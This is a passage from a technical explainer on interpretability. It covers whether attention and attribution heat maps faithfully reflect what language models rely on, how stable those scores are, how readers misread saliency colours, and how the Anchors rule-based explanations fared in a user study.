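The correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word separately. A likely reason is that a BiLSTM mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention layer, so a large weight at the position of "waste" also reflects the words around it. The same problem can arise in transformers, which also mix information between words.

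Their second test produced the best-known example. A model gave a review containing "what a waste of time" a clearly negative score of 0.01, with most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

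Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights after training, one review at a time, without changing the rest of the network, so no model had learned to attend to "was". Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one wrong, because a prediction can have several.

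They then tested whether the models needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word and comparing F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there proves little. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next checked how much attention maps vary by chance. They trained the same model with eight random seeds, the numbers that fix its starting weights, and compared the maps. On short film reviews the maps were similar. For patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered maps looked less unusual. This weakens the case against attention but does little to support it, because a map from one of those models may not hold for the next.

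Finally, they trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though these attention maps differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had built. To test which weights carried information, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
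|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly informative. The alternative weights were worse than no weights on film reviews, but as good as the originals on the anaemia notes. But the test shows that attention marks words useful for the task, and a model can attend to a useful word without basing its answer on it. Neither side had shown what drove the original predictions.

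Later work supports parts of both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that researchers could replace learned attention without loss in tasks that classify a single text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words until the decision flipped. Attention weights combined with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone.

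In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still call the debate unsettled, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says only that researchers often consider gradient methods more faithful. The AT2 results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that attention weights can help predict the effects of removing text, but do so better after calibration on real removals. A change in a raw attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on different words.

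### Correlated words and retrained models

The random seeds in that dispute lead to a more general problem. If "excellent" and "superb" nearly always appear together in the training data, training gives a model little reason to prefer one of them. One training run may rely on "excellent" and another on "superb", with equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

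- It is faithful, so a feature with a higher score in a model also ranks higher.
- It is stable, which here means that the same ranking applies to every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete, so it decides every pair and allows no ties.

To prove this, suppose one trained model scores "excellent" above "superb" and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one word first, say "excellent". A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. More computation can't fix this. If the features are fully interchangeable, two training runs produce opposite orders half the time.

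Their remedy gives up completeness by averaging the scores over many retrained models, typically 25, and reporting near-equal features as ties. This is practical for small models trained on tabular data, but it is impractical to train a frontier language model 25 times to produce a heat map of one paragraph.

The effect is common in tabular data. Caraker and colleagues retrained models on 77 public datasets, and in 52 of them at least one pair of correlated features changed order of importance in more than 10% of runs. In a simulated lending system with closely related kinds of income, 43.2% of rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models was used. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause the effect. In real loan data from Lending Club, no pair was unstable, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance.

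The theorem concerns rankings of features for a model as a whole, across retraining. It doesn't imply that a heat map of one text is wrong about the model that produced it. The risk comes when a provider replaces the model, because the new map may rank "superb" above "excellent" even if the predictions stay the same.

Caraker and colleagues also tested the idea on DistilBERT, a small language model. They made ten copies, added random noise to each copy's attention parameters, and ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the average attention each received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than 10% of the copies. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped half the time, and "not" and "bad" swapped 40% of the time. The mean rank correlation between the copies was 0.637.

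These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five random seeds, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable and the mean correlation was 0.956. Even 14.5% is a generous count, because with five models a single run that differs from the rest is enough to pass the 10% threshold. The artificial noise was also about twenty times as large as the changes fine-tuning made. Caraker and colleagues call the language-model results preliminary and acknowledge that attention weights don't satisfy the assumptions behind their calculations for tables. "Not" and "bad" were still unstable after fine-tuning, but most neighbouring tokens kept their order.

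### An error estimate for every word: DBSA

None of these experiments measures how uncertain a particular score is. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which is meant to do this. DBSA needs only the model's written answers, so it works on commercial models whose owners reveal neither internals nor probabilities.

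DBSA tests one word at a time:

1. Replace the word with a close neighbour in meaning. In the experiments, GPT-4 supplied synonyms.
2. Ask the model for many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, 40 each by default.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets of answers.
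5. Put all the answers in one pool, divide it at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. The p-value is the share of 500 such divisions that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over all the synonyms tried.

The energy distance is

E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the same among the altered ones. For example, if A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.22, E is 0.18. Subtracting B and C allows for the fact that the model's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't.

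It doesn't remove that variation completely. B and C include each answer's distance to itself, which is zero, so they are slightly too small. If a word has no effect and answers typically differ by 0.20, the average score with 40 answers per set is still 2 × 0.20 / 40 = 0.01. A heat map that stretches its colours to fit the largest score would show differences of that size in strong colours. The p-value guards against this because the random divisions contain the same bias.

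Averaging the p-values can also hide a swap that may have changed the answers. If three synonyms for a word have p-values of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.70, the average is 0.37, which obscures the low p-value of the first. A careful user would look at each swap separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

Rauba and colleagues begin with two requests for legal advice. The answers to one depend most on the alleged crime, while in the other the person's name gains influence, although it should not affect the advice. They call this an undesired reliance that could justify further investigation.

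A shift in the map could be a fact about the model, but repeated names in the answers could also cause it and should be ruled out first. If the answers repeat the name, swapping "John" for another name changes the text of every answer, and therefore the embeddings, even if the advice is identical. Replacing every name in the answers with the same placeholder before comparing them would remove this effect.

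A clinical example of DBSA shows why the colours in a heat map need error estimates. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man with breathlessness, swollen legs and congestion on a chest X-ray. DBSA highlights the five words with the largest effects, but none of the effects is significant at the 5% level. Even a list of random numbers has a top five, so without the p-values a doctor could easily conclude that the advice depended on those words.

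Rauba and colleagues take the non-significant result as confirmation that the model is stable, but it could also mean that 40 answers were too few to detect a real effect. An effect size with a confidence interval would be more useful, because an interval that excluded any clinically important change would justify the claim of stability.

### A correlation of 0.14

Rauba and colleagues also compared models by ranking the words of a prompt for each. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, was 0.14. That is lower than the correlation between GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B (0.38) or between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a model for writing image prompts (0.44), yet they cite the GPT pair as an example of higher alignment.

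The low figure could mean that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rely on different words, or that both rankings are mostly noise. Running DBSA twice on each model and correlating that model's two rankings would show which. Rauba and colleagues report no such repeats.

A standard formula shows how much depends on them:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are each model's correlation with its own repeat. If both are 0.9, an observed 0.14 implies a true correlation of about 0.16, so the models really do differ. If both are 0.2, the same 0.14 implies a true correlation of 0.7, so the models are fairly similar.

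There are reasons to suspect noise. The researchers used the clinical prompt to compare effect sizes across models, and not even its five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. If the correlations come from the same prompt, the rankings being compared may be mostly noise. Chance alone could also produce the result, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 50 words typically differs from zero by about 0.14 in either direction.

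Rauba and colleagues found that the correlation between the two models stabilized as they collected more answers. That is reassuring about the sample size, but a running estimate stabilizes partly because each new answer changes it less. Its stability doesn't show how closely a second, independent run would match. For now, the 0.14 supports no conclusion about how the two models differ.

### Separating the sources

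The basic remedy is to repeat each measurement without changing anything. In an invented example, "superb" scores 0.30 in one review and 0.18 in another, and repeated runs on the same review give scores with a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11, so run-to-run variation alone could easily produce the gap of 0.12. If each score is instead the average of ten runs, the standard error falls to 0.036, and the gap is more than three times the standard error.

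With many inputs, the same reasoning gives a split of the variance:

variance between the inputs' averages = real variance between inputs + (variance between repeats ÷ number of repeats)

Suppose that a developer scores a word in 20 prompts, five times in each. The 20 prompt averages have a variance of 0.0040, and the repeated scores within a prompt have a variance of 0.0050. Noise contributes 0.0050 ÷ 5 = 0.0010 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.0030 for real differences between prompts. With only one map per prompt, the total variance would be 0.0030 + 0.0050 = 0.0080, so more than 60% of the variation between maps would be noise.

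Rauba and colleagues propose a similar analysis as future work, one that would separate the variation caused by altering words within a prompt from the variation between prompts. Repeats of an unaltered prompt would need a separate term, since they measure neither kind of variation.

What to repeat depends on the method and the claim. LIME's random selection of altered copies should be repeated, as should DBSA's generation of answers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the response fixed when it compares attribution methods on six models, which removes one source of randomness but limits each result to that response. If the claim is about a kind of model and not one trained copy, the repeats should include new training runs, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with eight seeds. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With three synonyms per word, one DBSA map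 of a 50-word prompt requires over 6,000 answers, and ten repeats require over 60,000. A developer with less computing power could repeat the analysis for only the few words in dispute.

Repeated runs can't reveal a difference that comes from the method, because a biased method can produce the same result every time. To check for such a difference, the developer should score both inputs with each method or baseline. If "superb" matters more in the first review under all of them, the choice of method didn't create the shift. If the direction reverses, the developer should name the method when reporting the result.

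The last step is to delete the highlighted tokens and check whether the output changes as the map implies. Deleting any word can change a model's output, so the test needs a control. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on medical questions, though its scores explain a model's uncertainty about an answer rather than the answer itself. Blanking out the highest-scoring tokens changed the uncertainty more than blanking out randomly chosen ones.

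Testing a shift between two inputs requires removing the word from both. Suppose that the map of one legal prompt highlights the person's name and the map of another doesn't. An auditor could remove every mention of the name from each prompt, collect a few hundred answers with and without it, and count how often the model recommends accepting a settlement. If removing the name changes that share by 15 percentage points in the first prompt and 2 in the second, and removing a random word changes it by about 2 in both, the map correctly showed that the name matters more to the model in the first prompt. If the map shows leave-one-out scores, deletion only repeats the original calculation, and swapping in several other names would be a better test.

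## What do readers take from a heat map that it does not say?

An accurate heat map can still mislead, because readers have to judge each word's importance from its colour. People rate the importance of the same shade of red differently on different words, and they often draw conclusions about the model that the scores don't support. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

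### The same red on different words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English online reviews, with each word shaded between white and full red. The task description presented the colours as an explanation of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The workers rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important").

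In fact the colours were random and differed from worker to worker, which separates the effect of a colour from the effect of the word it highlights. Workers who go by colour alone should give "horrible" and "the" the same rating whenever the two have the same shade. If the colours had come from real scores, "horrible" would usually have been dark red, and nobody could have told whether its high ratings came from the colour or the word.

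Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings. The model predicts each rating from the colour and other properties of the word and sentence, and allows for some people rating higher than others. Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should, but five other properties also affected the ratings.

Readers gave longer words higher ratings than short words of the same shade, up to a length of about eight letters, after which ratings fell. Ratings probably rose because a longer word has a larger coloured box behind it. Readers gave lower ratings to words in long sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long sentence contains a wider range of shades, which makes readers reluctant to give any word the top rating.

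Ratings also rose gradually through the session, even up to the 150th sentence, perhaps because people give low ratings at first to leave room for stronger colours later. So the first heat map someone sees may seem weaker to them than an identical one seen an hour later.

Workers rated a word lower when other words in the sentence were redder, even if its own shade stayed the same. One worker gave a pale pink "Best" a 2 and explained that the other words were a deeper red. With a shared colour scale, where full red means the same score in every figure, readers can compare two maps correctly, but they still tend to judge each word against its neighbours.

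The last property was sentiment. Workers rated strongly positive or negative words higher than fairly neutral words of the same shade, which suggests that they mixed their own judgement of the review with the colours. One worker gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color". Some scepticism is reasonable because a heat map can be wrong about the model, but a reader who discounts every implausible word would also have discounted "Posting" in the newsgroup example, where the strange colour was the clue that the classifier relied on message headers.

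The size of these distortions is harder to determine. The test statistic for colour was 729, and those for the other five properties were between 1.6 and 4.4, but these figures reflect the reliability of an effect as well as its size. A repeat of the experiment in German, with 25 participants, longer sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, gives a better idea. On average, one point on its seven-point rating scale corresponded to about 1.7 units of the statistical model. A time expression such as "today" scored 1.7 units, or about one point, higher than a punctuation mark of the same shade. Numerals scored about 0.8 of a point higher than punctuation marks, and a capital first letter added about a quarter of a point.

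In a third experiment, 60 new workers rated real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Word length still affected the ratings, and so did a word's rank within its sentence. Sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect this time. But each worker saw the ordinary heat map for only 50 sentences, which gave 3,000 ratings instead of 7,500, so small effects were easier to miss.

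### The colour next door

Many words belong to phrases, so when a map colours "New" and "York" separately, readers have to judge how much the colour of one word indicates about the importance of the other. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested how readers do this, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and the same rating question. In the main experiment, 64 crowd workers saw random colours, and in a second, 36 workers saw SHAP scores from a fact-checking language model.

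They sorted neighbouring words into pairs that form a common phrase, such as "ice hockey", and pairs that merely stand side by side. With random colours, they found two opposite effects:

- Within a phrase, the left neighbour pulled the rating towards its own colour. A dark "New" made a medium-red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" made it seem less important.
- Outside a phrase, neighbours on either side pushed the rating away. A word next to an unrelated dark word seemed less important than the same shade next to a pale one.

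When the colours were random, a word's right neighbour within the same phrase had no detectable effect on the word's rating. When the colours showed SHAP scores, the right neighbour shifted the ratings of pale words towards its own colour and those of medium-red words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, while random colours don't.

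These results make it likely that neighbouring colours matter, but they don't give a designer a rule for correcting the effect. The evidence is also fairly weak, because two of the three significant effects with random colours had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049 and could easily fail to appear in a repeat of the experiment.

Blending the colours of words within a phrase isn't always a mistake. If a model responds to "New York" only as a pair, the division of the pair's score between the two words is partly arbitrary, and a reader who blends their colours may come closer to the truth. But an ordinary heat map contains no interaction scores, so the reader is guessing, and the guess will be wrong if the model treats the words separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether designers should keep presenting scores word by word. A method such as SPEX can report "never fails" as a unit, so readers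 would at least not have to make this guess.

The Wikipedia experiments also checked the earlier findings. The table shows which properties significantly changed the ratings in the three experiments by Schuff and colleagues and in the random-colour experiment by Jacovi and colleagues. A dash means the analysis did not include the property.

| Property | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia sentences, random colours |
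|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
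| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – |

The experiment with SHAP scores also reproduced the effects of word length, repeated exposure, capital letters and grammatical role. Word length is therefore the best-supported distortion, followed by repeated exposure. A property that appears in only one column could be a chance result, because each analysis tested many properties and pairs of properties.

Capital letters and grammatical role mattered in both fact-checking experiments and in neither sentiment experiment, so the task or the kind of text may matter more than the language. The Wikipedia result makes this explanation more likely than the one Schuff and colleagues gave for their German experiment, that capital letters had an effect because German capitalises all nouns. Most people would check the names, dates and numbers in a factual sentence, and they may have assumed that the model did the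 same.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues used their third experiment to compare the ordinary heat map with two alternatives. The first changes the colours to counteract the reader's expected error. For a word with score s, the statistical model from the first experiment predicts how important the word will seem in its sentence, and how important the same score would seem on a fixed reference word:

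predicted bias = u(s, this word in this sentence) − u(s, reference word)

Here u is the predicted perceived importance. The program makes a word paler if its bias is positive and redder if it is negative. Changing one word's colour also changes the rank of the others, so the program adjusts the colours in small steps and recalculates after each one. This removed 84% of the predicted bias for "I remain unhappy." and all of it for "Horrible service."

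Those percentages come from the same statistical model that made the corrections, so a proper test required new readers. With new readers, the corrected colours replaced the word-length effect with a different, equally distorting one. Schuff and colleagues count the disappearance of the repeated-exposure effect as a success, but exposure had no significant effect with the ordinary heat map in this experiment either, so the correction had little to remove.

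The second alternative puts a bar above each word instead of a colour behind it. All the bars have the same width, so a long word gets no more ink than a short one with the same score. This removed the effect of word length completely. The bars also have a fixed bottom and top, for scores of 0 and 1. Schuff and colleagues expected these reference points to stop people from judging words against each other, but a word's rank in its sentence still affected its rating.

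Most of the other distortions also remained with both alternative displays. Compared with the ordinary map, the bars lowered ratings overall by 0.6 units and the corrected colours raised them by 1.1. If the steps of the scale were as wide as in the first experiment, these shifts are about a third of a point and half a point. Neither level is the right one, because there is no correct rating for a shade of red, but readers of two reports with different displays may disagree about equally important words.

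Bar charts seem better than corrected colours for short texts. Corrected colours no longer have a fixed relation to the scores, so a caption such as "full colour = 0.5" would be false. The program would also have to track how many maps the reader had already seen. Bars keep the fixed relation but take up more space, which is a drawback for a prompt of several thousand tokens.

### Feeling that one understands

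Even a reader who judges every word's importance correctly may go wrong when working out from a few explanations how the model behaves in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied this inference with loan applications instead of text. Participants saw a table of 16 applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Cells such as credit history or number of dependants were red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, and a Shapley value set the strength of the colour. Each row was therefore a small heat map of one decision. Participants could also load other applications and try out invented ones.

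Chromik and colleagues suspected an illusion of explanatory depth. People with this bias, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002, think they understand how a device works until they have to explain it. To look for it, the researchers asked participants several times to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that participants thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 that they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions. One group was 40 people from a university mailing list, who worked with a moderator on a video call. The other was 107 crowd workers with at least an undergraduate degree, who worked alone.

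| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without colours | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The colours made the crowd workers feel that they understood more. Having to write an explanation was enough to lower that feeling in the moderated group. The crowd workers stayed confident until they saw their results, and then rated themselves lower than they had before seeing any colours.

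Six of the test's eight questions asked for the predicted risk of a new applicant, in bands of 20 percentage points, and the other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Participants had therefore learned something, but much less than they thought.

We can't tell from the study how much of that knowledge came from the colours, because nobody took the test without having seen them. The questions were also hard enough that someone who knew that a bad credit history greatly raises the risk could still pick the wrong band. Some of the final drop in self-ratings is to be expected after any disappointing mark.

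Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments give some idea of where they went wrong. They noticed that features interact, but often over- or underestimated how much. Some remembered fragments, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed the contribution of another feature. Others assumed that a higher value of a feature always pushes the risk in one direction, and called the model illogical when they found an exception. Someone reading a heat map of text could make the same kind of mistake after seeing "fails" highlighted in red in "never fails to impress".

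### Answers that the explanation doesn't contain

In the loan study, the researchers asked people to generalise. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when an explanation can't answer a question. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom and showed them models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each worker saw four kinds of explanation:

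- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, the workers judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one could be checked against the explanation. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model used BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Workers should therefore have answered "cannot infer" to the statement that increasing both would increase the predicted risk.

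Most people did reasonably well on what the charts showed, with 85% correct for the chart of two measurements and 68% for the bar chart, compared with 53% for the sentence and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse on statements they couldn't check. Only 39% chose "cannot infer" for the sentence, and the rates for the other three explanations were significantly lower. With the bar chart, people who gave a definite answer were also more confident than those who chose "cannot infer".

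Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. The design only partly supports this, because each explanation had its own statements, and some may have been more tempting than others. The quiz format may also have discouraged people from choosing "cannot infer", which they chose fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight statements. Many people also know that a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, so they may have filled a gap in the chart with their own beliefs, much as the readers of coloured reviews did with emotional words.

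Xuan and colleagues describe people as over-interpreting explanations in two ways, inferring local facts from global explanations and global facts from local ones, but their study gives better evidence for the first. The bar chart summarised the whole model, and people used it to decide how particular changes would affect a prediction. The statements about the local explanations were about how important the displayed measurements were for the same person's result, so they mainly tested whether people inferred too much about that one case. For a printed heat map, the more worrying inference is from one input to all inputs, and the errors in the loan study are closer evidence for that.

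Like the bar chart, an attention map, or a gradient map that ignores the sign, shows strength but not direction. A reader may well assume that a dark word supported the label, although it could have counted against it. Neither study used text, so how often readers make this mistake with words is an open question.

### Which readers, and which maps

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* includes a small study that used heat maps from a language model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In the study, 18 undergraduate computer science students tried three kinds of display, each with an explanation written by a second AI model. The heat map got a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. Yet the students answered nearly all the comprehension questions about the three displays correctly, from 95% for self-described novices to 100% for those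 with the most experience.

The researchers take the small gap as a sign that their tool helps beginners. But when almost everyone answers almost everything correctly, a test can't show much about differences or misreadings. The students could also have found the answers in the written explanations without understanding the colours. Those explanations can also mislead. An automatic check of the statements about heat maps against the underlying scores confirmed 181 of 204, so about one in nine failed.

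The evidence on how people see the colours is even narrower. It comes from laypeople who rated one word at a time in single sentences, and the English reviews were at most 11 words long, counting punctuation marks. Schuff and colleagues used only shades of red, so their results don't cover maps that also mark opposing words in blue. A developer who scrolls through a 10,000-token prompt has a different task and may make different errors.

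Expertise may protect against some of these errors more than others. In the disease study, people with more education did better on both kinds of statement, but 79% of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. Specialists may therefore over-interpret heat maps too, though the study doesn't show whether they also see long words as redder. They probably do if the cause is the larger area of colour, which is the same for every reader.

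A team that relies on heat maps could check how its own readers interpret them by repeating the random-colour experiment. It would shade the words in its own prompts at random, ask colleagues to rate single words, and test whether anything besides the shade predicts the ratings. Schuff and colleagues recommend running such a test for each new audience and task, and have published their data and analysis code.

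## How can a claim about many inputs be stated and tested?

People usually read a heat map to predict what the model will do with other inputs, and they tend to generalise with more confidence than their test results justify. A conclusion such as "this model treats 'not' as praise" doesn't state which inputs it covers, so nobody can check it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of testable rules for such claims, one about the model's outputs and the other about the attribution scores.

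### Words that settle the answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published *Anchors* (2018) two years after LIME, with a method meant to fix one of LIME's faults. The paper shows LIME explanations of two short film reviews, one with "not bad" and the other with "not good". "Not" supports the label "positive" in the first and counts against it in the second. Both explanations can be right, as the arithmetic of "not bad" shows, but neither specifies when it applies. Someone who has seen only the "not bad" review may expect "not" to support "positive" in the next review too.

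Their alternative is a rule called an anchor: if certain words are present, the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the other words are. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", and the answer is "positive". Two numbers describe an anchor A:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here x is the original text, f(x) is the model's label for it, and z is a randomly altered copy. Precision is the share of altered copies containing the anchor that keep the label. Coverage is the share of all altered copies that contain the anchor. A rule qualifies if its precision is at least 0.95, and the method searches for the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. A rule that requires the complete text always qualifies, but it applies to almost no other text. If "bad" is missing from a review, the rule doesn't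 predict the model's label, so a reader relying on it should answer "I don't know".

Anchors can express context directly. A part-of-speech tagger labeled "play" a verb in "I want to play ball" and a noun in "I went to a play yesterday". The anchor for the verb label was a preceding particle, such as "to", and the anchor for the noun label was a preceding determiner, such as "a".

Anchors can also expose a fault. One system replied "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph. The anchor was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture. A heat map might have coloured "What" too, but the colour would not have shown that the word was enough by itself to produce the answer.

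### How the search finds an anchor

A text of 20 words has about a million possible anchors, so the program builds them up word by word:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every text.
2. Make new candidates by adding one more word from the text.
3. For each candidate, generate altered copies that keep its words, run the model on them, and count how often the label stays the same.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2. Drop any candidate with less coverage than the best anchor so far, since adding words can only reduce coverage.
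5. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the largest coverage.

Step 3 uses most of the computation. To avoid wasting runs on poor candidates, the program keeps upper and lower bounds on each one's precision and takes new samples where the ranking is still uncertain. A candidate becomes an anchor only when its lower bound passes 0.95. The explanations in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to speed up the method by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

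The result depends heavily on how the program alters the text. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same grammatical type. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the published code, by default, replaces each word outside the anchor with probability one half, using the token "UNK". The code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage.

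With this default, each word survives half the time, so any four-word anchor applies to 1/16 of the altered copies. Coverage measured on those copies therefore depends only on the anchor's length. Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of real documents that contain the anchor. For a positive restaurant review, they report an anchor of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. That coverage looks high for four specific words appearing together in one review, but the definition is at least based on texts that people wrote.

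An anchor can omit an important word because the input repeats it. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "food" and "great", and a review contains "food" once and "great" five times. If the anchor is just "food", the label changes only when all five copies of "great" are removed, which happens one time in 32. The precision is 0.97, so "food" qualifies as an anchor without "great". Lopardo and colleagues prove that such omissions can occur when a word appears often enough.

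They also found that the anchors for neural networks consisted of the words with the largest slopes, after each slope was weighted by the word's rarity. An anchor may therefore contain much the same words as a gradient map highlights, but it adds a claim about other texts and an estimate of how often that claim holds.

### A test with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated readers, using three kinds of model on three sets of tabular data. A single anchor covered only 1% to 29% of the new cases, but it gave the right answer in 93% to 99.7% of those. A simulated reader who applied LIME's weights to every new case was right in 66% to 81% of them.

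They then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tables. In one, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, it predicted whether someone released from prison would be arrested again. The other two tasks used a system that answered questions about a picture, with a different picture each time.

For each table task, the students browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its answers on ten new cases. They did ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one table and anchors for the other. For each picture, they predicted 20 answers before seeing explanations and 20 after. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". Precision below is the share of the students' answers that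 were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases they chose to answer.

| Task | Explanation | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Income | One LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Income | One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Income | Two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Income | Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
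| Rearrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | One LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | One anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest | Two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Rearrest | Two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First picture | One LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| First picture | One anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
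| Second picture | One LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second picture | One anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

The problem with LIME is clearest for the first picture, where students answered nearly twice as many questions after one LIME explanation as before, but were right slightly less often. With an anchor, they answered fewer questions than before, but 93.0% of those answers were right.

LIME matched or beat anchors on precision in two of the six comparisons. With one explanation each, LIME reached 98.1% on rearrest and anchors reached 97.8%. With two each, LIME reached 89.9% on income and anchors reached 87.4%. But LIME's results were erratic. A second LIME explanation raised precision on income by more than 20 points but lowered it on rearrest by 25 points, to below its level with no explanation.

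Multiplying precision by coverage roughly estimates the share of all cases the students got right, and LIME scored higher on this measure in all six comparisons. For the first picture, students with LIME got about 41% of all questions right and 30% wrong, while students with an anchor got 30% right and 2% wrong. Anchors are the better choice where a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. On the income data with two explanations, however, both groups got about 8% wrong, and the LIME group got more right, although it took over three times as long.

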